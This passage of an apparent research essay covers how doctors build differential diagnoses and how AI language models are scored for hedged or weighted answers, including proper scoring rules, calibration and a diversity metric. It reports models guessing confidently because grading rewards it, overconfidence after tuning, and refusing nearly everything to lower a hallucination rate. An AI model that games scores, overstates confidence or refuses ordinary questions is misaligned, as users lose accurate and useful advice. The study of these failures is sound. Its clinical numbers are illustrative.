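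One language model identifies which questions involve the value, and another rates the stance of each answer. Training gives extra reward to stances that have recently appeared less often than their target frequency. In two preliminary runs, the model learned to favor the rewarded side of one value while its answers on a second value moved closer to the target. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other, so neither run reached the target.

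The practical version matches the mix across all relevant questions, which would be a serious weakness in diagnosis. A model could meet a 50/30/20 target by telling 50% of patients that they have pneumonia, 30% that they have tuberculosis and 20% that they have an embolism, without mentioning a second possibility to any of them. To prevent this, the target would have to apply to each case, and someone would have to know the right weights for each case.

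### When asking works, and who asks

Dierking and colleagues imposed the bias deliberately, whereas companies train on many objectives at once. Value positions also differ from diagnoses. Neither way of planning a trip is the correct one, but the patient's findings support pneumonia more than embolism, and a model should resist an instruction to treat them as equally likely. The test prompts also specified which side to take, and none asked an open question such as "what else could this be?" A patient who can already name tuberculosis has less need of the assistant's list.

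For ordinary questions, a user can probably recover many of the missing alternatives by asking for a list, as long as the model learned about them. Asking the same question again is a poor substitute when the collapse is severe. Jang and colleagues note that their remedies can't add options the model has effectively ruled out.

The harder problem is that people need a reason to ask for alternatives. Most users know that a political question has another side, but a patient who reads "pneumonia" may not know that tuberculosis fits the same symptoms, and the answer doesn't mention it. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain answers almost as often as on emphatically confident ones. Doctors have learned to ask what else could explain the findings, so they are more likely than patients to prompt for alternatives, even though they need the help less. Developers can add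 the request to the standing instructions that accompany every question, so that patients don't have to think of it.

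## How clinicians build and use a differential diagnosis

Medical students learn a diagnostic procedure that includes asking what else could explain the findings. Doctors use the resulting differential diagnosis to choose tests and treatment, often well before they know which disease the patient has. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, with mixed results. The procedure also suggests what an adviser should tell someone when several explanations are still possible.

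### From findings to a ranked list

The doctor begins by summarizing the patient's story in a sentence or two, keeping the details that help tell diseases apart. For the invented patient, these are the fever, the chest pain and the bloody cough. The doctor also includes how long the illness has lasted, because a cough lasting weeks points towards tuberculosis and a sudden start points towards embolism.

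Next, the doctor thinks of possible diagnoses. Some come to mind at once, and the doctor finds others by deliberately searching through the organs and processes that could cause the symptoms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) puts the capacity of working memory at about four items, which limits how many diagnoses a clinician can weigh under time pressure.

The doctor then adds unlikely conditions that would be dangerous to miss. *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors* describes a checklist that includes a question about "must-not-miss" diagnoses. A treatable disease that could kill the patient tonight may belong on the list at a 2% probability, even though an equally unlikely but harmless one does not. A good differential therefore differs from a list of the most probable diagnoses, and cutting it off at a fixed probability can remove some that the doctor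 needs to consider.

The doctor then ranks the diseases by how common each is among similar patients and how well it fits the findings, and notes danger separately. Moving embolism to the top of the list "to be safe" would misstate the evidence, so it is better to leave it third and mark it as urgent.

### What one test result does to the list

The doctor now looks for a test that would distinguish between the candidate diagnoses. The numbers in this example are illustrative and should not guide the care of a real patient. Suppose a blood test comes back negative in 30% of patients with pneumonia, 30% of those with tuberculosis and 5% of those with an embolism. After a negative result, the doctor updates the list by multiplying each disease's starting probability by the chance of a negative result in that disease, then dividing each product by their sum, 0.25.

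| Condition | Before the test | Chance of a negative result | Product | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 50% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 60% |
| Tuberculosis | 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 36% |
| Embolism | 20% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 4% |

The probability of embolism drops from 20% to 4% because a negative result is six times as common in the other two diseases as in embolism. The ratio of pneumonia to tuberculosis stays at 5 to 3, since the test doesn't distinguish between them. A positive result would change the probabilities much less, giving about 47% pneumonia, 28% tuberculosis and 25% embolism.

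Separating pneumonia from tuberculosis takes a different test. Suppose a sputum test is positive in 80% of patients with tuberculosis and 2% of the others. A positive result would raise the probability of tuberculosis to 94% and lower that of embolism to under 2%, although the test does not check for clots. The drop comes entirely from assuming that the patient has exactly one of the three diseases. Real patients often have more than one condition, and *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that more than half of people aged 65 and over do. A careful doctor would therefore check whether tuberculosis explains all the findings before ruling out embolism.

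### How likely is likely enough to act on

The list doesn't yet tell the doctor whether to treat for embolism. The usual treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents further clots but can cause serious bleeding. Pauker and Kassirer worked out in the 1970s how probable a disease must be before treatment is worth its risks. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the definitions. The benefit is how much better off a patient with the disease is when treated than when untreated. The harm is how much worse off a patient without the disease is when treated. If the probability of disease is $p$, treatment is worthwhile when $p \times \text{benefit}$ is greater than $(1-p) \times \text{harm}$, which means when

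$$p > \frac{\text{harm}}{\text{harm} + \text{benefit}}$$

If the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, the treatment threshold is a 10% probability of disease. Embolism starts at 20%, so the doctor should treat for it if no test is available, even though it is the least likely of the three diagnoses. A negative test lowers its probability to 4%, so the doctor can then set it aside. An answer that named only pneumonia would have left out embolism, the diagnosis that mattered most to the decision before testing.

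Thresholds vary widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can be lethal without quick action, so doctors may treat it even when it isn't very probable. But they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Each action also has its own threshold. A 36% probability of tuberculosis may be enough to isolate the patient but not to start months of drugs.

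The threshold also depends on the patient's values. In the version of the formula that Djulbegovic and colleagues use for this, it rises in proportion to how heavily the patient weighs the harms of treatment. Someone who minds bleeding three times as much would have a threshold of 30% instead of 10%, and could reasonably decline the anticoagulant when the probability of embolism is 20%. The blood test would not change that decision, because even a positive result would raise the probability only to 25%.

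Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extended the idea to testing. It sets two thresholds: below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. For the illustrative blood test and a treatment threshold of 10%, these are about 8% and 40%. Even a positive result would leave the probability of embolism below 10% if it started under 8%, and even a negative result would leave it above 10% if it started over 40%. The invented patient is between the two thresholds, so the test is worth doing if it is safe and cheap. If the result will take hours, the doctor can start the anticoagulant now and stop it if the test is negative.

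The same reasoning applies to deciding when to stop testing. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what the doctor does. So the doctor can stop while still uncertain, once no remaining test would change the plan. The decision to stop is provisional. Among patients with a 4% chance of embolism, one in 25 has one, and new breathlessness would be a reason to reconsider the diagnosis.

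Few doctors do this arithmetic at the bedside. Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians have not widely used the model, partly because its thresholds often seemed implausibly far from those seen in practice. They also show that the model can count the same outcome twice when a disease is defined by the event that treatment aims to prevent, such as a recurrent clot. The model is useful here because it shows that a decision requires a probability for each serious candidate diagnosis and some idea of the benefits and harms of treatment.

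### Stopping too soon

Premature closure means settling on a conclusion before considering reasonable alternatives or missing information. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber and colleagues, 2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors. Ninety involved injury, and 33 of those involved a death. The study found cognitive causes in 74% of the cases and causes in the health system, such as poor communication, in 65%. Premature closure was the most common cause, while inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

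The study is the standard source for the claim that doctors go wrong by stopping too soon, but its method favors that finding. The cases came from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, so they could not include doctors who stopped early and were right. Hindsight may also have influenced the reviewers. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) gave doctors eight ambiguous case histories and asked which cognitive biases were present. The doctors couldn't agree, and they reported twice as many biases when the outcome implied the diagnosis was wrong.

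An experiment avoids both problems. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, asked 58 medical students to diagnose 12 written cases. Some included a prominent but misleading detail, such as past prostate cancer in a man whose correct diagnosis was cirrhosis of the liver.

| Misleading detail | Average accuracy score | Mistakes matching the detail | Reading time per word |
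|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 13% | 0.49 seconds |
| At the start | 11% | 33% | 0.44 seconds |
| At the end | 17% | 30% | 0.46 seconds |

When the misleading detail came first, students read the rest of the case faster and made more mistakes, as if they had already settled on an answer. The researchers acknowledge that the students might instead have been reading to confirm their first idea. The instructions may also have encouraged early stopping, because they told students to work quickly and said that first impressions are often correct. Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because a misleading detail at the end caused nearly as many matching mistakes without a significant drop in reading time.

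Al Essa and colleagues put more weight on lack of knowledge than Graber and colleagues did, and Sánchez concludes that knowledge gaps and biases contribute about equally to errors. The disagreement matters in practice because a reminder to consider alternatives can help only a doctor who has learned that tuberculosis fits these symptoms but didn't think of it.

### Trials of the remedies

The best-supported remedy is deliberate reflection. According to *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, doctors give a first diagnosis, then list the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those they would expect but don't see. They do the same for each alternative diagnosis before choosing one. In earlier reviews, deliberate reflection was among the most consistently successful ways to improve diagnosis.

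Listing alternative diagnoses and weighing the evidence for them doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) gave 186 students four cases each. One group gave only a first impression, and two others also had to list alternatives and the evidence for and against them.

| Group | Right first impression | Right diagnosis somewhere on the list | Right final diagnosis |
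|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Asked for two alternatives | 49% | 70% | 42% |
| Asked for six alternatives | 45% | 72% | 41% |

Students who reflected listed the right diagnosis much more often, but they were no better at choosing it. They switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one 30 times and from the right one to a wrong one 40 times. Naming alternatives is a separate skill from weighing them. Asking for six alternatives did no better than asking for two, but the students asked for six wrote only about three on average. More experienced clinicians may gain more from reflection. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a study in which conscious deliberation helped residents (qualified doctors in training) on complex cases but made students less accurate.

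Checklists are the other common remedy. Some are general reminders about how to think, and others list the possible causes of a particular symptom. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested both kinds on 90 students, who diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath. Students with no help were right 49% of the time. Asking students to write down and rank their hypotheses gave 53%, not a significant improvement. Adding a list of 17 conditions raised accuracy to 75% when the list included the right one. When it didn't, accuracy was 43%, slightly below the 49% without help, yet average confidence was higher, at 68 out of 100 against 59. An incomplete list can therefore make people more confident without making them more accurate, even when they know, as these students did, that it may be incomplete.

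General reminders have done poorly. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a mnemonic, SLOW, that prompted doctors and students to question their certainty, consider the opposite and imagine the worst case. Participants who used it solved an average of 2.8 out of ten cases, compared with 3.1 for those who didn't. Doctors in separate interviews liked the tool and felt it made them more thoughtful. The online trial could have missed a modest benefit, because about three-quarters of those who started it did not finish properly, but the contrast between its results and the interviews is a reason not to judge such tools by how helpful they feel.

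Few trials have tested diagnostic checklists with real patients. In *Checklists to prevent diagnostic errors*, Ely and Graber (2015) tested symptom checklists in emergency and urgent care and found no significant reduction in errors, though this was a pilot trial and a larger one might find an effect. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) reviewed this research and concluded that diagnostic checklists were not ready for clinical use.

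Overall, the tools seem to help a little. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) combined 29 studies with 2,732 participants. Without the three studies that trained people with the tool beforehand, the average improvement was 0.20 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person using a tool would do better than about 58% of people without one.

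### A similar method in intelligence work

Intelligence analysts face a similar problem when they explain a hostile government's behavior from fragmentary evidence. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), former CIA officer Richards Heuer described a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst then favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

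The table shows that evidence that fits every hypothesis can't help a clinician choose between them, however striking it is. The invented patient's bloody cough is consistent with all three diseases, so it does little to distinguish them.

But a simple count of inconsistencies leaves out how probable each hypothesis was initially. After the negative blood test, pneumonia and tuberculosis would tie, though one has a probability of 60% and the other 36%. Simple marks also don't show how strong the evidence is. If the test were negative in 20% of embolism patients instead of 5%, the analyst would probably still mark the result as inconsistent with embolism. But the probability of embolism would then be 14%, and treatment would still be justified.

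The few experiments on this method are not very encouraging. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner and colleagues, 2008) found that it reduced the tendency to favor an initial hypothesis, but only among people with no experience of intelligence analysis. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts trained in the method with untrained colleagues on a task where each hypothesis had a correct probability. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent with one another. As with the students who reflected, laying out the alternatives did not help the analysts judge how likely each one was. Correcting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

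### A standard for an advisory answer

A good advisory answer to a question with several live explanations should contain six things, each of which addresses a problem described above:

1. **Named candidates.** A vague hedge isn't enough, but two or three well-chosen alternatives usually are.
2. **Rough weights.** With a threshold of 10%, the difference between 20% and 4% decides the treatment, and the word "possible" covers both. The difference between 20% and 22% rarely matters.
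3. **Evidence for and against each candidate.** This lets the reader notice a misread finding or supply a missing one.
4. **A flag on any dangerous candidate.** Ranking by probability alone can put the most urgent condition last.
5. **The next question or test.** The answer should say how each result would change the plan.
6. **A recommendation.** The students who had the right diagnosis on their lists often chose a different one, and a patient is likely to find that choice even harder.

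An answer to the invented patient might read:

> The most likely cause is pneumonia (about 50%), which fits the fever and chest pain. Tuberculosis (about 30%) would fit the bloody cough, especially if you have been ill for weeks. A blood clot in the lung (about 20%) is the least likely but most urgent. It would fit the chest pain and the blood, though a high fever counts somewhat against it. You should go to an emergency department now, wearing a mask in case it is tuberculosis. It would help to tell the doctors when the cough began and whether you have ever had serious bleeding. They may treat you for a clot while they wait for a blood test. If the test is negative, a clot becomes unlikely (about 4%) and they can probably stop that treatment.

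None of these trials tested an answer in this format, and the evidence that reflection and checklists improve final diagnoses is weak. The case for the standard rests mainly on what people need to know to make a decision. It also depends on the probabilities being roughly right, because an adviser who wrongly put embolism at 3% in the same polished format would persuade the patient not to get treatment. How people respond to such answers is a separate question that matters for doctors who consult an AI as well as for patients.

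### When one answer is better

Listing alternatives takes time and can distract people from a correct first impression. AHRQ describes an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues in which checklists lowered students' accuracy on easy cases, while a list of specific diagnoses raised it on hard ones.

A useful rule is to mention an alternative if it is probable enough to change what the person should do, or if a simple question or test could make it that probable. If a patient's sputum test, scan and symptoms all point to pneumonia, adding remote possibilities would only cause worry and needless tests. The rule also covers emergencies in which every possible cause calls for the same first step. Someone with crushing chest pain should be told to call an ambulance before hearing a list of what might be causing it.

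## How to score single answers, hedged answers and weighted lists

A good advisory answer includes rough weights, but most tests of language models only compare the model's top answer with an answer key. Suppose one model estimates that the invented patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia, 30% of tuberculosis and 20% of embolism, while another estimates 95%, 4% and 1%. Both put pneumonia first, and half of such patients have it, so both models earn the same mark. Yet a doctor with a 10% treatment threshold would treat for embolism after reading the first list but not the second.

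### A penalty for wrong weights

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a penalty for weather forecasts that separates the two lists. For each of the $K$ candidates, take the stated probability $p_i$, subtract 1 if the candidate proved true or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The penalty is the average:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the 1 or 0, and lower is better.

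| List | If it is pneumonia | If it is tuberculosis | If it is embolism | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 | 0.127 | 0.260 | 0.327 | 0.207 |
| 95/4/1 | 0.001 | 0.608 | 0.628 | 0.309 |

The overcommitted list scores better for the half of patients who have pneumonia, but so much worse for the others that its average penalty is about 50% higher. A test therefore needs many patients, because the overcommitted list has an even chance of scoring better on any single patient.

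If $q_i$ is the real probability of each condition, the expected penalty splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)$$

The second part is 0.207 for this patient whatever the model outputs, because the findings leave the diagnosis uncertain. The first part is the penalty for reporting the wrong weights, which is zero for the honest list and 0.102 for the overcommitted one. Statisticians call this kind of score a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual beliefs.

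Some reasonable-looking scores aren't proper. Suppose a model's score is the probability it gave to the true diagnosis. The honest list scores 0.38 on average, while putting 100% on pneumonia scores 0.50, so this rule rewards overcommitment. Taking the logarithm of that probability makes the score proper. The logarithmic penalty averages 1.03 for the honest list and 1.91 for the overcommitted list. The penalty is infinite if a model gives the true diagnosis no probability, which makes it very harsh on short lists.

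The Brier penalty can also score single answers and hedged answers on the same scale as weighted lists, if any condition the answer doesn't name is given a weight of zero.

| Answer | Weights scored | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Lists all three with honest weights | 50/30/20 | 0.207 |
| Lists all three as equally likely | 33/33/33 | 0.222 |
| "Pneumonia, but I'm only 50% sure" | 50/0/0 | 0.250 |
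| Lists all three but overcommits | 95/4/1 | 0.309 |
| "Pneumonia" | 100/0/0 | 0.333 |

An honest hedge scores better than a bare answer but worse than a list of alternatives with even crude weights. A hedge without a number, such as "probably pneumonia", can't be scored until someone decides what probability "probably" stands for. Scoring a bare answer as 100% confident is harsh but defensible, since the readers tested by Zhou and colleagues relied on plain answers almost as much as on emphatic ones.

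The penalty does not reflect how dangerous an error is. Moving 15 points from tuberculosis to pneumonia gives 65% pneumonia, 15% tuberculosis and 20% embolism. Moving them from embolism instead gives 65% pneumonia, 30% tuberculosis and 5% embolism. Both lists have an expected penalty of 0.222, but only the second puts embolism below the treatment threshold. A test for medical use would need a separate check for conditions that are dangerous to miss.

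### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Grading only the top answer may also change how models behave. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such grading helps explain why models still state plausible falsehoods after post-training. If a right answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above one that has the same knowledge but admits when it is unsure. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rate an honest admission below a fair answer containing falsehoods.

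Their remedy is to announce a penalty for errors in the question itself. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points while "I don't know" costs nothing. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. For the invented patient, answering "pneumonia" breaks even at a penalty of 1 and loses a point on average at a penalty of 3.

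Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the prompt set out scoring equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and also raised the other three models' scores.

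The safeguard also helped slightly when the model was told that errors carried no penalty. But the model never abstained in that version and instead chose the better of its two answers, so the result doesn't show whether abstaining is useful.

The argument is convincing about incentives but weaker about causes. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, concedes that evaluations don't directly cause false answers. Developers use benchmarks to decide which methods and versions to keep, but neither paper shows by experiment that different benchmarks led developers to produce a different model. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that RLHF and DPO have reduced some kinds of false answers, such as common misconceptions, so they don't present post-training as simply harmful.

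Another objection is that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that admitted ignorance in even 30% of its replies. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* attributes this view to Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, who also expects that estimating uncertainty would make the models much more expensive to run. The prediction about users is plausible if the chatbot simply refuses to answer, but "pneumonia or tuberculosis, and this test would tell you which" is useful advice.

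That difference also exposes a gap in the proposed scoring, which stops a model from guessing by penalizing errors but gives it no reason to name the alternatives. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining is deliberately simple, and that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. In diagnosis, the simplification discards much of what the model knows. At a penalty of 3, the best response for the invented patient is "I don't know", although the model can narrow the illness down to three conditions. Under the Brier penalty, that response scores 0.333, the same as a bare "pneumonia".

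### How often models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) built the AA-Omniscience test around the same concern, that models do best by attempting every question when errors don't lower their scores. Its main score rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and does neither for refusals. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly.

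This rate varies widely between models. The same article reports 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

If a model fails to answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 88% means about 35 wrong answers and five refusals, while a rate of 48% means about 19 wrong answers and 21 refusals. The rate doesn't show how often a user will see a wrong answer, because it leaves out the questions that the model gets right. A model with 67% accuracy and a rate of 48% gives a wrong answer to about 16% of all questions, and so does a model with 20% accuracy and a rate of 20%.

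A model can also get a low rate by refusing nearly everything, so a low rate alone is a weak reason to choose a model for advice. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Gemini 3 Pro guessed on nearly nine in ten of the questions it couldn't answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed on about half. Their developers faced much the same public leaderboards, so benchmarks that reward guessing can't be the only influence on how often a model guesses. We can't tell from these figures which stage of training made the difference. We also can't tell whether either model would mention tuberculosis, because the test covered only short factual answers.

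### Calibration before and after preference tuning

To measure calibration, researchers usually collect many answers, sort them into bins by confidence, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

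A model that gives pneumonia 95% for every patient like the invented one is right half the time, so its ECE is 0.45. A model that gives 50% has an ECE of zero. ECE usually uses only the top answer, so a 50/49/1 list would also have an ECE of zero, although it gives embolism only 1%.

The probability a model gives to an answer's tokens can differ from the numerical confidence it reports when asked how sure it is. Preference tuning can affect these two measures of confidence differently.

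The best-known evidence about token probabilities comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (2023). It compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the letters A to D on multiple-choice questions with how often those letters were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of any other changes OpenAI made between the two versions.

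The DPO experiment by Slocum and colleagues is better on that point because its starting model had already been through SFT. They note that raising the temperature corrects this kind of overconfidence well on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token. So the tuned model still ranks the options sensibly, and its main fault is that the gaps between their probabilities are too wide.

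A base model can be well calibrated and still mislead readers, because each sample gives one specific answer with no sign of doubt. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a calibrated base model gives each date about one chance in 365, so the date it samples is almost always wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts of this kind, a calibrated base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appeared exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

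A tuned model that replies "I don't know" has to depart from the frequencies in its training text, so some loss of calibration to those frequencies is worth accepting. The loss becomes a problem when tuning moves probability to a specific diagnosis, such as "pneumonia", instead of to an admission of doubt.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023), the classic study of stated confidence, tested models tuned with RLHF, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, on factual questions. The models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). Calibration improved further when the models gave several possible answers before stating their confidence. This suggests that listing alternatives can make the weight on the top answer more accurate, as well as telling the reader about the others.

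Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities in the same tuned models. Leng and colleagues compared stated confidence before and after preference tuning, and found that it crowded towards the top of the scale afterwards. These findings are compatible, because a tuned model's stated confidence can be better than its token probabilities and still worse than it was before tuning.

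The experiment with announced penalties measured confidence by whether models answered or abstained. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, although the instructions were to answer only when more than 75% sure. At a penalty of 9, a negative score means that fewer than 90% were right.

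This is strong evidence that leading models from late 2025 were overconfident about obscure facts even when the prompt explained the stakes. It isn't evidence about the effect of preference tuning, because the study included no earlier versions of the same models. The evidence that preference tuning harms calibration still comes from small open models, and it is stronger for token probabilities than for the confidence stated in the answer.

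### Safe answers that are no use

A model can be perfectly calibrated but unhelpful. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients with a cough have a 90% chance of pneumonia and the other half have a 10% chance. A model that gives every patient a 50% chance has an ECE of zero, but a doctor can't use it to decide whom to treat. If pneumonia alone is scored as a yes-or-no question, the Brier penalty is 0.25 for that model and 0.09 for one that gives the two groups 90% and 10%. The Brier penalty therefore depends on how informative the weights are as well as how well calibrated they are.

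Vague answers are harder to catch. "You have an illness affecting your chest", given with 99% confidence, would score well on either measure if the grader accepted it. A list of 200 diseases would almost certainly include the right one. A score for lists has to account for their length and how specific each item is.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that makes the trade between coverage and length explicit. It turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For diagnosis, it could work like this:

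1. Collect past patients whose diagnoses are now known, say 99 of them, and record the probability that the model gave to each patient's true diagnosis.
2. Subtract each probability from 1, so that a high score means the truth surprised the model.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. In general, for $n$ patients and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, take the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
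4. For a new patient, include every condition whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.75, the set contains every condition with a probability of at least 25%. For the invented patient, those are pneumonia and tuberculosis. For a target of 95% coverage, the cutoff is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every condition with a probability of at least 15%, which adds embolism, but other patients' sets may also grow.

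The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. An overcommitted model often gives the true diagnosis a probability of only 1% or 4%, so its cutoff is very high, and its sets must include many unlikely diagnoses to reach the same coverage. Developers can therefore compare models by the average length of their sets at a fixed coverage, and the model with the shorter sets is more useful.

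But the guarantee is an average over patients, and it assumes that new patients resemble the old ones. For the invented patient, the set with only pneumonia and tuberculosis has an 80% chance of containing the true disease, not 90%. It also leaves out embolism, whose 20% probability is twice the treatment threshold. A hospital that used such sets as its differentials could meet its coverage target and still miss treatable clots. If the model generates its own list of candidates, a disease missing from that list can't enter the set at any cutoff.

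### Counting distinct useful answers

Another approach is to ask how many different useful answers someone would find after several attempts. Le Bronnec and Yokota, who ran the temperature tests on published case conferences, proposed a measure for this in August 2026 called Validated Task Coverage (VTC). For a question $x$ and responses $y_1$ to $y_k$, it is

$$\text{VTC}_x(y_{1:k}) = u_x\Big(\bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \tau_x(y_i)\Big)$$

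The function $\tau_x$ takes one response, discards anything invalid, and maps different wordings of the same useful answer to a single item. The union pools the items from all the responses and counts each item only once. The function $u_x$ then scores the pool. In diagnosis, the score is the share of a reference list that appears in the pool.

Suppose the reference list for the invented patient is pneumonia, tuberculosis and embolism. One model's three responses are "pneumonia or bronchitis", "a lung infection, probably pneumonia, or else TB" and "pneumonia or lung cancer". After mapping, the first and third responses contribute only pneumonia, and the second contributes pneumonia and tuberculosis. The pool has two of the three reference conditions, so the VTC is 67%. A model that describes pneumonia in three different ways gets 33%. A model that gives the full list every time reaches 100%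 with its first response.

The VTC score after one attempt measures alternatives within an answer, and its growth over further attempts measures useful diversity across samples. This makes VTC better suited than embedding distance to questions about lost alternatives, since embeddings may place two rival diagnoses close together.

For each of the 302 diagnostic cases, the reference list combines the published differential with the final diagnosis. The median list has eight conditions. The researchers mapped every condition to a standard medical vocabulary so that synonyms would count as one. They ran the four models at three temperatures, with reasoning on or off, for a total of 24 configurations. On average, one attempt of up to seven diagnoses recovered about 20% of the reference list, and five attempts recovered about 33%.

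They then asked whether simpler measures would pick the configurations with the best coverage. One was the quality of a single attempt, which for diagnosis is the share of its conditions that are on the reference list. The other was surface variation, which for most tasks is the number of different outputs before the mapping merges equivalent ones. The table shows how many of each measure's top five configurations were also in the top five by VTC, and how far their average coverage fell short of the best.

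| Task | Top five by single-attempt quality | Top five by surface variation |
|---|---|---|
| Designing molecules | 4 of 5 (7.1% short) | 4 of 5 (7.1% short) |
| Repairing software | 0 of 5 (25.0% short) | 0 of 5 (25.0% short) |
| Finding bugs | 2 of 5 (12.3% short) | 3 of 5 (3.2% short) |
| Diagnosis | 0 of 5 (13.8% short) | 4 of 5 (3.5% short) |
| Searching for evidence | 4 of 5 (2.2% short) | 0 of 5 (16.2% short) |

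Neither measure was reliable across tasks. In diagnosis, choosing by quality tended to favor configurations with low coverage. The configuration with the highest single-attempt quality, a version of GLM-4.7, had the second-lowest coverage after five attempts, while the one with the best coverage, a version of Qwen3.6-27B, had the third-lowest quality. A hospital that chose its model by the quality of individual answers would probably have ended up with one that found fewer of the plausible conditions over several attempts.

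Surface variation did much better in diagnosis, but the comparison favored it because the researchers counted only different wordings of conditions already on the reference list. A raw count of different diagnoses, including implausible ones, might have done worse.

The coverage figures also depend on the reference lists. The scoring gives no credit for plausible conditions missing from those lists, and it requires an exact match, so a closely related diagnosis may not count. The absolute scores therefore probably understate how many sensible alternatives the models found. Comparisons between models are more reliable because every configuration was scored against the same lists.

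VTC also doesn't penalize wrong or remote suggestions, except by limiting each attempt to seven diagnoses. It ignores weights, so a model that weighted the invented patient's conditions 95/4/1 would get full coverage. To test weighted lists, researchers could allow a model one response with at most five conditions, check it against a list that doctors had agreed on, and apply the Brier penalty to its probabilities once the true diagnoses were known. Developers could use some of these scores as training rewards.

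## How well language models produce differential diagnoses

Two studies from March and April 2026 gave opposite impressions of how well language models produce differential diagnoses. One reported failure rates often above 80%. In the other, physicians rated 83% of a model's responses as strong on alternatives. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was tested in both studies and was among the weakest models in the first. Much of the difference comes from the studies' different tasks and scoring methods.

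### A strict test

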